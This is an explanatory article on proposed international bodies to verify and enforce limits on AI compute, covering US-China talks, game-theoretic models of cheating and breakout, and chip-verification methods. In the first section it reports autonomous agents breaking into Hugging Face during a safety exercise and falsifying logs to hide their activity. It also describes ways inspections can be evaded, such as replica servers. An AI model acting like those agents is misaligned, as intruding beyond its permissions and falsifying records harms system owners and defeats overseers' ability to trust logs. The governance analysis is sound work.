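# International joint oversight bodies for AI-enforced non-proliferation and what would keep them stable

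## What a joint oversight body is, and what AI would do in it

A joint oversight body is an organisation that several states fund and govern together to check, and sometimes enforce, their compliance with an agreement. For example, the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) pay for it, elect its council and admit its inspectors to their chemical plants. Researchers and campaigners have proposed a similar body for artificial intelligence (AI). It would stop states and companies from building or spreading AI that its members had agreed was too dangerous. In some proposals, AI systems would do part of the monitoring or enforcement.

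No organisation has the power to check whether a state is keeping to a limit on AI, despite calls in 2026 for an international AI body. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but its members review evidence and write reports, and do not carry out inspections.

The debate borrows most of its vocabulary from arms control. *Non-proliferation* means preventing more states or groups from acquiring a dangerous capability. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to get them. *Verification* means collecting evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. An OPCW inspector, for example, watches workers destroy a stock of mustard gas and compares the quantity with what the state declared. *Enforcement* means stopping or penalising a violation once someone has found it, as the UN Security Council tried to do when it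 sanctioned North Korea for its October 2006 nuclear test. Different bodies often handle verification and enforcement. OPCW inspectors report what they find, and governments decide on the penalties.

"Non-proliferation" is a slightly awkward word for AI. The 1968 treaty distinguished between five states that already had the bomb and everyone else. With AI, the capability in question is mainly building or running systems above an agreed limit. The systems that people fear most may not exist yet, so a limit would often have to bind the leading states too, which is much harder to ask of them than helping to stop other states from gaining the capability.

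### Three roles for AI

An agreement can limit AI itself, as a nuclear agreement can limit plutonium. A state promises not to train a model above a certain size, and human inspectors check that it complies.

The inspectors can also use AI as a tool, while still judging for themselves whether a state has cheated. A program might search satellite images for signs of an undeclared data centre, or go through the operating records of a million chips and pick out the few hundred that an inspector should review.

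AI can also be the enforcer, deciding that a violation has happened and stopping it without an official approving that step. For example, it might shut down a data centre. The term *AI-enforced* covers any agreement in which AI systems do some of the monitoring, judging or stopping, from using an image classifier to almost fully automated enforcement. In most published proposals, AI is only the technology being limited. Some also give inspectors AI tools or make AI the enforcer.

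The difference matters because the two kinds of error have different consequences. A human analyst may still catch a site that a classifier misses, but an automated enforcer that makes a mistake shuts down a member that has kept its word. Every member also has to believe beforehand that nobody, including the company or state that built the enforcer, has tampered with it. A 2026 incident gives them reason to doubt this. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Those agents were not treaty monitors, and the episode does not prove that a monitor would behave the same way, but it is relevant because an AI monitor would also read and produce logs.

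### Why the limits fall on computing power

An agreement needs something that inspectors can count, such as the chips that provide *compute*, the computing power used to train or run AI. Algorithms and trained models are harder to count because ideas spread through papers and people, and anyone with access to a model file can copy it. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. The largest training runs also need tens of thousands of these chips working together, usually in very large buildings with power lines and cooling plant that are difficult to hide. Tracking chips from the factory onwards is therefore at least conceivable.

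A limit on compute is usually a *FLOP threshold*, a cap on the arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that a developer may use to train a model. The European Union's AI Act contains a threshold of 10^25 operations, though crossing it only brings extra duties. A good AI chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, and in practice a training run gets perhaps 40% of that. Ten thousand chips then deliver 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach 10^25 after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds and how long they have been running can therefore estimate the most compute anyone could have used to train a model there.

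A FLOP threshold is an imperfect proxy for danger, however, because it measures how much computation goes into a model rather than what the model can do. As algorithms improve, developers can get the same ability from fewer operations, so someone must have the authority to lower the threshold over time.

Governments already restrict access to chips, but they do it against each other rather than jointly. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Chinese orders for it were few because China was trying to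 build its own supply. He thought the Chinese were "probably many years behind", though he has a policy to defend, so his estimate should be treated with some caution. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes President Donald Trump telling reporters on 20 November that "China makes chips too" and reports him saying that China would make them itself if the United States would not sell them. Either way, control over a handful of suppliers works only while there is no second supply chain outside the agreement, and export restrictions give China a reason to build one.

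### What any design has to settle

Four questions apply to every proposal: who pays, who decides, how a member could evade the rules, and what happens when it does.

A joint oversight body can run into trouble if a large contributor stops paying. Many international organisations rely on *assessed contributions*, compulsory payments that members divide by an agreed scale, because a body that depends on voluntary donations has to please its donors. Voting raises a similar difficulty. The strongest states may refuse to join if a majority can bind all members, but giving them vetoes would let any one of them block action against itself.

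*Defection* means breaking the agreement. A member can defect secretly (with a hidden data centre or chips missing from the register) or openly, by withdrawing. Inspectors can help against secret defection, but not against a government that announces it is leaving. In that case, the outcome depends on how fast the other members can respond. If the departing state can gain a decisive capability before the others respond, it has achieved *breakout*. An agreement has *stability* when each member expects to do better by complying than by defecting, and continues to expect this when circumstances change, such as when a new government takes office or someone finds a cheaper way to train models.

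### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China build the most advanced AI systems, so a joint body that lacked either one would leave out most of what it was meant to control. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Beijing in May 2026, their governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI. They defined it further in late September, when Xi visited Washington.

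The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" for exchanging views on risks and benefits, a next exchange "by November 2026", and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. China's Foreign Ministry published its results as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). On AI, the Chinese account closely matches the American one. *Urgent* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, lists the same exchange of views, a next round in November and an incident channel. Neither account mentions a limit on anyone's AI, an inspector or a shared budget.

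The governments did differ over terminology. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint noted in *US-China AI hotline?*. In official American usage, "SI" is now another name for AI, whereas researchers use *superintelligence* more narrowly, for AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Negotiators who wanted to ban superintelligence would first have to agree on which meaning applied.

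The incident channel is a hotline that relies on each government to report its own incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side, and would probably need technical staff. He thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson separated research accidents from deliberate attacks. That distinction is sensible, but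 the hotline is weakest at establishing it, because a government that launched an attack has every reason to call it an accident or report nothing, and a duty to notify gives the other side no way to check.

Bessent said in September that future talks might also cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Keeping such capabilities from terrorists is the easiest form of non-proliferation, because neither government gives anything up by helping. In a November speech, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

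The two governments disagree sharply about who should make the rules. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called in October for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). His ministry wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance. Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A UN-run inspectorate would directly conflict with that position, but a two-country arrangement might still be possible.

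Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Xi asked for more coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to the Xinhua account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA pointed out that neither government put this in a written statement. Trump announced the same day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a new position for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win. WGCU could not report what the guardrails would be, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply.

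Reporting from the summit leaves it unclear whether officials also held the dialogue's November session. The presidents should next meet at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. So far the two countries have a forum for talking, a planned hotline, an unwritten understanding about military AI and a promise of guardrails. Both leaders may intend to keep the understanding, but neither has offered the other a way to check that a person, and not a program, approved a given military decision.

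### The case for "AI safety in parallel"

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, July 2026) argues that binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, instead proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks of its own AI because it thinks its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Under this approach, each government makes the most important decisions itself, and contact between them helps both improve at safety and learn more about each other.

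Part of Sheehan's argument is that even leading researchers do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful. He therefore thinks it matters more that both countries get better at building AI safely than that they agree to do the same things. They could start by sharing ways to test models for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. Sheehan accepts that such exchanges can leak know-how, since testing for an ability is sometimes close to building it. His rule of thumb is that a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. He also thinks the two countries can learn from each other, because American research on the safety of advanced models is more established, while China has four years' experience of making companies register and test their models.

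The other part is about suspicion. Leaders who know nothing of the other side's precautions will assume there are none and race harder. Sheehan argues that talks can correct this even without trust, because officials who have thought seriously about a risk sound different from those who have not. He concedes that these officials may still not act. He also warns against bargaining over safety, with China promising precautions in return for looser chip controls, because a half-hearted concession would not produce real safety work. If he is right, any body that rewards its members' restraint with access to chips may have the same problem.

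Events since July mostly fit his forecast. The September agreement was about exchanging views, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. VOA reported him as saying that the United States leads but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both men could prove too pessimistic if negotiators ever turn the "joint guardrails" into rules. But three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington was tightening chip restrictions, and Bessent said afterwards that the understanding on military AI would not affect the competition.

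Sheehan presents "not possible right now" only as a judgement about politics. He treats binding agreements as a bonus, names a non-proliferation treaty for AI among the more ambitious ideas, and allows that his own approach might prove insufficient. The harder objection is that parallel action is limited even when it goes well. It works against dangers that a government would want to remove at home regardless of its rivals, such as a model that leaks a recipe for a pathogen or an agent that breaks into a hospital. It does much less where caution means falling behind, because each government may press on for fear that the other will, even if it would prefer that both hold back. A joint oversight body is meant to remove that fear, which better conversation does not, by giving each side evidence of what the other is doing and a penalty that both would rather avoid.

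## When a member gains by cheating

Fear keeps both governments racing in what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states have agreed to limit their AI, and each must decide whether to comply or cheat. Each does best by cheating while the other complies, but both do worse if both cheat than if both comply. If they choose only once, each cheats, because cheating leaves it better off whatever the other does.

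Treaty members decide each year whether to comply, so a state that cheats now may lose other members' cooperation later. How much this deters cheating depends on how likely inspectors are to detect it. A short calculation gives the chance of detection that an agreement would need. Its payoffs are illustrative because nobody has measured what a government would gain by breaking an AI agreement.

### The detection rate that makes compliance pay

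Let each period be, say, a year. Let T be a state's payoff for a period in which it cheats while others comply, R its payoff when everyone complies, and P its payoff once the agreement has collapsed and everyone races. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P. Let d be the weight a government puts on the next period, so that with d = 0.9 a benefit next period counts for 90% as much as the same benefit now. Let q be the chance that inspectors detect a violation in any one period, and assume that detection ends cooperation for good.

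A state that always complies gets R this year, dR next year, d²R the year after, and so on. These add up to R/(1−d).

Call the total value of cheating V. The cheat collects T now. With chance q, inspectors catch it and it gets P in every later year, which is worth P/(1−d). With chance 1−q they miss it, and next year it is back where it started, with a prospect worth V. So:

V = T + d[qP/(1−d) + (1−q)V]

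Solving for V gives:

V = [T + dqP/(1−d)] / [1 − d(1−q)]

Compliance pays when R/(1−d) is at least as large as V. Multiplying both sides by (1−d) and by [1 − d(1−q)] turns this into:

R[1 − d(1−q)] ≥ (1−d)T + dqP

Collecting the terms in q then leaves the compliance condition:

q ≥ (1−d)(T−R) / [d(R−P)]

The top of the fraction reflects what the cheat gains before anyone notices, and the bottom reflects what it loses afterwards. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the condition is q ≥ 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11, so inspectors would need only a one-in-nine chance each year of noticing a violation. The required chance is this low because the cheat gains 2 a year only until it is caught, then loses 2 a year for ever.

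A less patient government needs closer watching. At d = 0.8 the required q rises to 0.25, and at d = 0.5 it reaches 1, so only certain detection is enough. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), which is about contracts between software agents, proves more generally that if detection is certain, mutual compliance is an equilibrium above some level of patience, meaning neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone. But mutual cheating is also an equilibrium, because a state that expects its rival to cheat every year has no reason to comply. Good inspection can therefore keep an agreement going but may not be enough to start one.

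### When cheating can win outright

So far, the worst that a cheat can do to the others is to enjoy a few good years before they find out. Breakout changes this. Let b be the chance, in each period, that a cheat whom inspectors have missed wins outright, perhaps by building a system that gives it a decisive military advantage. From then on it receives W every year, and no one can punish it. The value of cheating becomes:

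V = T + d[qP/(1−d) + (1−q)bW/(1−d) + (1−q)(1−b)V]

The three terms in the bracket cover a cheat that inspectors catch, one that wins, and one that has neither won nor been found out. The same steps as before give the breakout condition:

R[1 − d(1−q)(1−b)] ≥ (1−d)T + dqP + d(1−q)bW

Keep the earlier numbers, and add W = 10 and q = 0.5. If b = 0.1, the left side is about 1.79 and the right side 1.40, so compliance pays. If b = 0.3, the left side is about 2.06 and the right side 2.30, so cheating pays, even though the inspectors are no worse than before. Solving the condition for q shows how good they would have to be:

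| Chance of breakout per period (b) | Chance of detection needed (q) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 |

Patience is also no longer a remedy when breakout is possible. Without breakout, the required q falls towards zero as d approaches 1, because a very patient government cares almost entirely about the long punishment. With b = 0.3, it falls only to about 0.51, because the gain from breakout lasts as long as the punishment.

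Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call this difficulty the "power shift problem". They ask how the United States could reassure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. States usually hold each other to their promises through repeated dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer care how others treat it. An article in *War on the Rocks* adds that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and that a race for a lasting monopoly may provide no similar basis for agreement.

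There may well be no prize as large as W. Patell and Guest point out that the winner would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear, which is very hard against a nuclear power. But a government that wrongly expects to win will be just as tempted to cheat as one that is right.

Breakout may also become more likely while an agreement is in force. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop improving their best models but keep installing chips. In its example, compute doubles every six months, so a state that starts cheating in month 24 has 16 times the compute it had at the start. A follower six months behind the halted leader would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it cheated after two years. The leader therefore has less time to respond as the pause goes on, and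 needs more monitoring to deter cheating.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, treats an agreement as supportable when that monitoring costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In his example, monitoring becomes too expensive at month 18.9, when the follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. If each country carries out matching safety research that the other can verify, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

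Gan wants to test Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. In all his results, a member gains by cheating well before the five years are up. The dates should not be read as forecasts, since he takes several inputs from a separate AI Futures Project worked example, assumes the payoffs, and fixes the leader's breakout window at 12 months. The direction of the effect seems more reliable. A pause that freezes models but lets the stock of chips grow becomes harder to keep every month, which is an argument for limiting chips too.

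### What the first defector gains

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, offer a more hopeful calculation of whether an agreement built on such hardware would survive the temptation to defect first. The hardware is a security processor attached to an AI chip. It could let the chip's owner prove facts about what the chip has computed, or block forbidden computations altogether.

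They give continued cooperation a value of 1. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both sides, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI. Winning is worth U(W). P(doom) is the chance that an unrestricted race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the chance that the first state to defect goes on to win. Once the other side detects the defection, it abandons the agreement too and the race begins. The agreement is stable if the defector's expected payoff is below the value of cooperating:

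U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

Aarne and Petrie suppose that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power and that P(doom) is at least 10%. The agreement then holds unless a government thinks its chance of winning by defecting first is above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74. They base the 10% on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. Their figure is higher because they expect more risk without coordination and also count lesser catastrophes.

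Their P(W|D) combines what q and b do separately in the earlier model. If the victim notices at once, two equal rivals restart the race together and the defector's chance is close to 0.5. A long secret head start pushes it higher. P(doom) has the opposite effect, because it reduces the value of a race even to the state most likely to win it. If winning is worth 1.5, then a risk of catastrophe above one third makes defection irrational however large the head start. (Aarne and Petrie give the general threshold as 1/U(W), but their own inequality implies 1 − 1/U(W). The two agree only when U(W) is 2.)

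Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the result is sensitive to what governments want. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the defector needs only a 56% chance of winning, and P(doom) has to be about one third to bring that threshold back to 75%. They also concede that treating defeat by a rival as equal to extinction is unrealistic. If defeat were worth half as much as the existing balance, the threshold in their main example would fall from 74% to 61%, because losing would be less bad for the defector.

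Getting a state to join is harder than getting it to stay, because a state that is already well ahead has a high chance of winning without a treaty. Aarne and Petrie think that even a state with an 80% chance might plausibly join, but with their example values it narrowly would not, because 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 is 1.08, slightly more than the 1 it would get from cooperating. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe above one in six, or if the state that was behind offered concessions worth the difference. Such concessions matter for the United States and China, since the leader has the least to gain from an equal bargain.

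Aarne and Petrie also compare two ways of using the chips. Under a verification-based agreement, the chips only report, and each state remains physically able to break the rules. Under a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work, and changing the rules takes cryptographic signatures from all or most members. A state that secretly finds a flaw in the hardware could then remove the restrictions on its own chips while its rivals' chips stay restricted, and it may be able to block a rule change by withholding its signature. Under verification alone, the rivals can respond as soon as they detect the violation, so the first defector's head start is smaller. Aarne and Petrie therefore think verification-based agreements would probably be more stable.

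The same freedom also means that if a verified agreement collapses, both sides hold large stocks of unrestricted chips, and the race that follows could be very fast. Aarne and Petrie note that this danger might discourage defection. They accept that verification alone would be too weak if a state could win or do catastrophic damage within hours of breaking the rules, before anyone could respond, though they did not find this plausible in 2025. Their preference therefore depends on b being small over the time detection takes.

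### If racing is ruinous for everyone

Aarne and Petrie do not assign a value to the danger of a race. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who wants to race is already committed to a high value. People who urge the United States to build superintelligence first usually assume that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman base their argument on this assumption and on the premise that states are well informed and care above all about survival.

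They think three dangers follow. If superintelligence could overcome a nuclear deterrent, China or Russia would have reason to attack an American project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. If neither attacked, the United States would still have to control a system stronger than any army, after progress so rapid that methods of control might not have kept up. And if it did control the system, the few people in charge would hold overwhelming power at home, which could end the democracy the project was supposed to protect. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that the United States could lose the race, provoke a war that might turn nuclear, or lose control of the AI.

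If all this is right, cheating on a compliant partner is worse than complying, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. Each state wants to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Their illustration gives 10 to each side if both cooperate and 1 to each if both race. When only one side races, their argument implies that it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table has these two numbers the wrong way round, which would make cooperating the best choice whatever the rival did.)

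In the first model above, this means that T is smaller than R. The required q is then negative, so a state does better by complying even without inspectors. The remaining problem is that each state may doubt the other will comply. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, a state should comply if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. They conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still work, and that its main purpose might be to establish some initial trust.

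But this depends heavily on the score of 0 for holding back alone. A state that does so may end up at its rival's mercy, which Katzke and Futerman themselves class as a worst case for a government concerned with survival. If that outcome scored −50 instead, the state would need to be about 86% confident that its rival was complying before it was worth holding back. The game would still be a trust dilemma, but verification would have to be very good.

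The breakout condition can be applied to Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, with d = 0.9 and no inspection. If an undetected cheat has a 30% chance per period of winning, a member gains by cheating once victory is worth more than about 13, compared with 10 for mutual restraint. Their trap argument should therefore deter only governments that believe victory would be little better than mutual restraint, or worse. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons for believing this, but a leader who expects to control both the system and its consequences will not accept them.

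One of their examples shows what verification could do for a more cautious leader. An American government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds. To change this decision, inspectors would have to bring the 20% estimate below 10%, which they could do without proving that China was complying.

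Katzke and Futerman doubt that such a treaty would need much enforcement, because the prospect of conflict might be enough to deter defectors. But deterrence still requires someone to notice the defection. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) similarly think that threats to sabotage a rival's AI project can keep the peace only while states can see clearly into each other's projects.

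### If only one side would cheat

The analysis so far treats the two states as alike, but Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, was published in July by a defence-policy think tank in Virginia. They expect American courts and agencies to make American companies obey a treaty more or less faithfully, and the Chinese Communist Party to make sure that Chinese companies do not. They also argue that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else down while it tried to speed up.

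The model can represent this by giving each state its own q, which may be close to 1 for the United States, with its courts, journalists and whistleblowers, and close to 0 for China. The United States would then comply while China cheated, giving China a one-sided advantage. But the objection fails if inspectors can raise China's q above the required level, because China would then comply out of self-interest, whatever it had intended when it signed. Dodge and Hochberg's case therefore depends on their claim that meaningful verification is "almost impossible" against an adversary.

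Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can write a legal brief and draft a phishing campaign, which leaves an inspector with nothing to count. (According to a note, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing this passage, and the two of them edited it.) This is a strong argument against policing how people use AI, but a much weaker one against limiting training, where inspectors would count chips and the hours they run. Dodge and Hochberg say that inspectors could not check those either, yet they also describe chips as a chokepoint that Washington can control.

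Dodge and Hochberg's evidence of evasion comes from American export controls. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. These cases show that determined buyers can evade a rule, but China never agreed to this one and loses nothing when smugglers break it. A treaty would at least give Beijing something to lose. The leaks also weaken the case for Dodge and Hochberg's own remedy, which is for Washington to deny China chips as broadly as possible and move as fast as it can.

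Gan's model partly supports the claim that cheating gives an advantage to the state that is behind. A follower that cheats while the leader is paused does catch up. But in his example, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader's advances and has less left to copy as the gap closes, so it takes 12 months to make up a six-month lag.

Dodge and Hochberg's historical argument is stronger. Other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to respond. Both models above assume that detection ends cooperation, so a failure to respond undermines them. If r is the chance that governments act on a violation their inspectors have found, deterrence depends on q × r. If inspectors catch half of all violations and governments act on one in five of those, q × r is 0.1, which is below even the 0.11 needed without breakout. With a 10% chance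 of breakout per period, governments would need to act on at least 68% of the violations these inspectors catch.

According to another paper from the same think tank, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), Washington is usually "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because officials want to protect the process of arms control. If so, better sensors alone would not solve the problem. It might be better for an agreement to set the response in advance, so that members do not have to find the political will to act after each report. But a false alarm can do more damage when the response is more automatic.

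### What inspection gives away

States rarely accept thorough inspections, which is puzzling if more detection is always better for an agreement. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state can always prove that it is complying by letting the other side look around. A state often refuses because inspectors would also learn other things, such as where its defences are weak.

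An agreement therefore has to give inspectors a good enough chance of catching a violation without giving their own government too large a military advantage from what they learn. If no level of access does both, there is no workable deal. With too little access, the inspecting state can't be sure that the other is complying, but with too much, it may be tempted to break the agreement itself and use what it has learned.

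In Coe and Vaynman's formal model, as in the one above, a state that might arm weighs the chance of success against the chance of losing the benefits of a deal. In theirs, the state also chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, which raises the chance of detection but can worsen its prospects in a war. They then look for this trade-off in three cases that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

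A state that obstructs inspections can look like it is cheating even when it has nothing to hide. The clearest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. On Coe and Vaynman's account, Saddam Hussein's government had nothing to hide but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to try to overthrow him. The remaining inspections could not convince the world that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes, and this contributed to the 2003 war.

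Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain resisted them for fear of revealing its own weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period covered only the building of large warships, which states could count reliably through espionage. During the Cold War, too, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor from outside. The superpowers accepted inspections only in the rare cases where they thought inspectors would learn few secrets.

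The breakout condition can show how the two requirements conflict. Suppose that hosting inspectors exposes secrets and so lowers a state's payoff by x per period, whether it complies or cheats. Both R and T then fall by x. With b = 0.3, the agreement needs a q of 0.57 at x = 0, about 0.66 at x = 0.5, and about 0.77 at x = 1. Reaching those higher rates probably requires more intrusive inspections, which raise x further. Once x passes about 1.8, a state does better by cheating even if detection is certain.

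How severe this would be for AI depends on what inspectors need to see. Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses look alike and AI will be spread throughout both. They think superintelligence is different because a project to build it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can spot without anyone's permission, and a state could keep military AI in other buildings. They add that this could change if developers learned to train across many sites or with much less compute.

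Their distinction faces a further difficulty because, as Gan notes, an AI company uses the same chips to serve customers, train stronger models and do safety research. Images of the building from above therefore don't show which of these it is doing, and someone may have to look inside. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) suggests judging any new technology by whether it helps states monitor from outside, whether it lets them control what they reveal, and whether it makes concealment easier. Aarne and Petrie's processors are meant to provide that control by letting a chip's owner prove a particular claim without opening everything else to inspection.

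Even states that expect cheating sometimes reach a deal. In a later book on arms control, Vaynman finds that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, sometimes makes rivals unsure enough about each other to try an agreement. States that had relied on informal understandings tend to choose light monitoring, while those that had expected deception take a calculated risk and insist on intensive verification. On Vaynman's account, then, governments as distrustful as Dodge and Hochberg are of Beijing have sometimes signed agreements, provided they could inspect, whereas Dodge and Hochberg treat that distrust as a reason not to negotiate at all.

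## How compliance with AI limits could be checked

Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^25 operations, and a government declares 100,000 AI chips at four sites, all serving customers. Inspectors would have to confirm that the chips are at those sites, that they are being used as declared, and that the government has no others. Visits and sensors can help with the first two, but they cannot reveal chips at sites the inspectors do not know about.

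Three long reports cover most of the available methods, and all of them allow for a government determined to cheat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that most methods need years of research, but that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Scher and Thiergart wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judges that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), warns that a state could probably get around the hardware-based methods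 until researchers make substantial progress.

The figures in years below are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024.

| Method | What it can show | What inspectors learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and filming chips on site | Declared chips are present and stay there | Size and layout of the site | Under 1 year |
| Tracking chips from the factory | How many chips exist and who received them | Production volumes and customers | Register under 1 year, full chain of custody 1–3 years |
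| Location signals from chips | Each chip's rough position | Little else | 2–4 years |
| Re-running declared work | A sampled job happened as described | Code and model weights, unless a neutral site shields them | Needs years of research |
| Power and network sensors | Whether chips are doing undeclared work | Possibly some details of the model | Early laboratory tests |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Any violation that staff know about | Whatever staff reveal | Could start soon |
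| National intelligence | Undeclared sites and false declarations | Whatever satellites and spies can find | In use |

### Counting chips on site

Inspectors would compare serial numbers with a register, put tamper-evident seals on the servers and install their own cameras. They could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1% of the 100,000 declared chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

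Making sure that a chip is real is harder. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an American indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing that the equipment works and, for more certainty, verifying a chip's identity with a secret key stored inside it.

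Video inspection is cheaper but easier to fake, since AI can now generate a convincing live feed. Another option is to pick some chips at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to an embassy or other office nearby. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as highly effective and think it would cause little disruption, because data centres already swap out faulty chips. But they are writing about American export controls, where the usual opponent is a smuggler. A government could make better replicas than a smuggler could, and it would control the roads to the embassy.

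### Tracking chips from the factory

Registering chips at the factory gives inspectors some evidence about sites they have never seen, because they can work out how many chips are unaccounted for. If factories have made 5 million chips and members can show inspectors 4.9 million, nobody can be hiding more than 100,000. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could count new chips as they leave.

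But the count has to be very accurate. By the earlier estimate, a training run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, so 100,000 missing chips could complete one in three days. Millions of chips are already in use with no central record of where they went.

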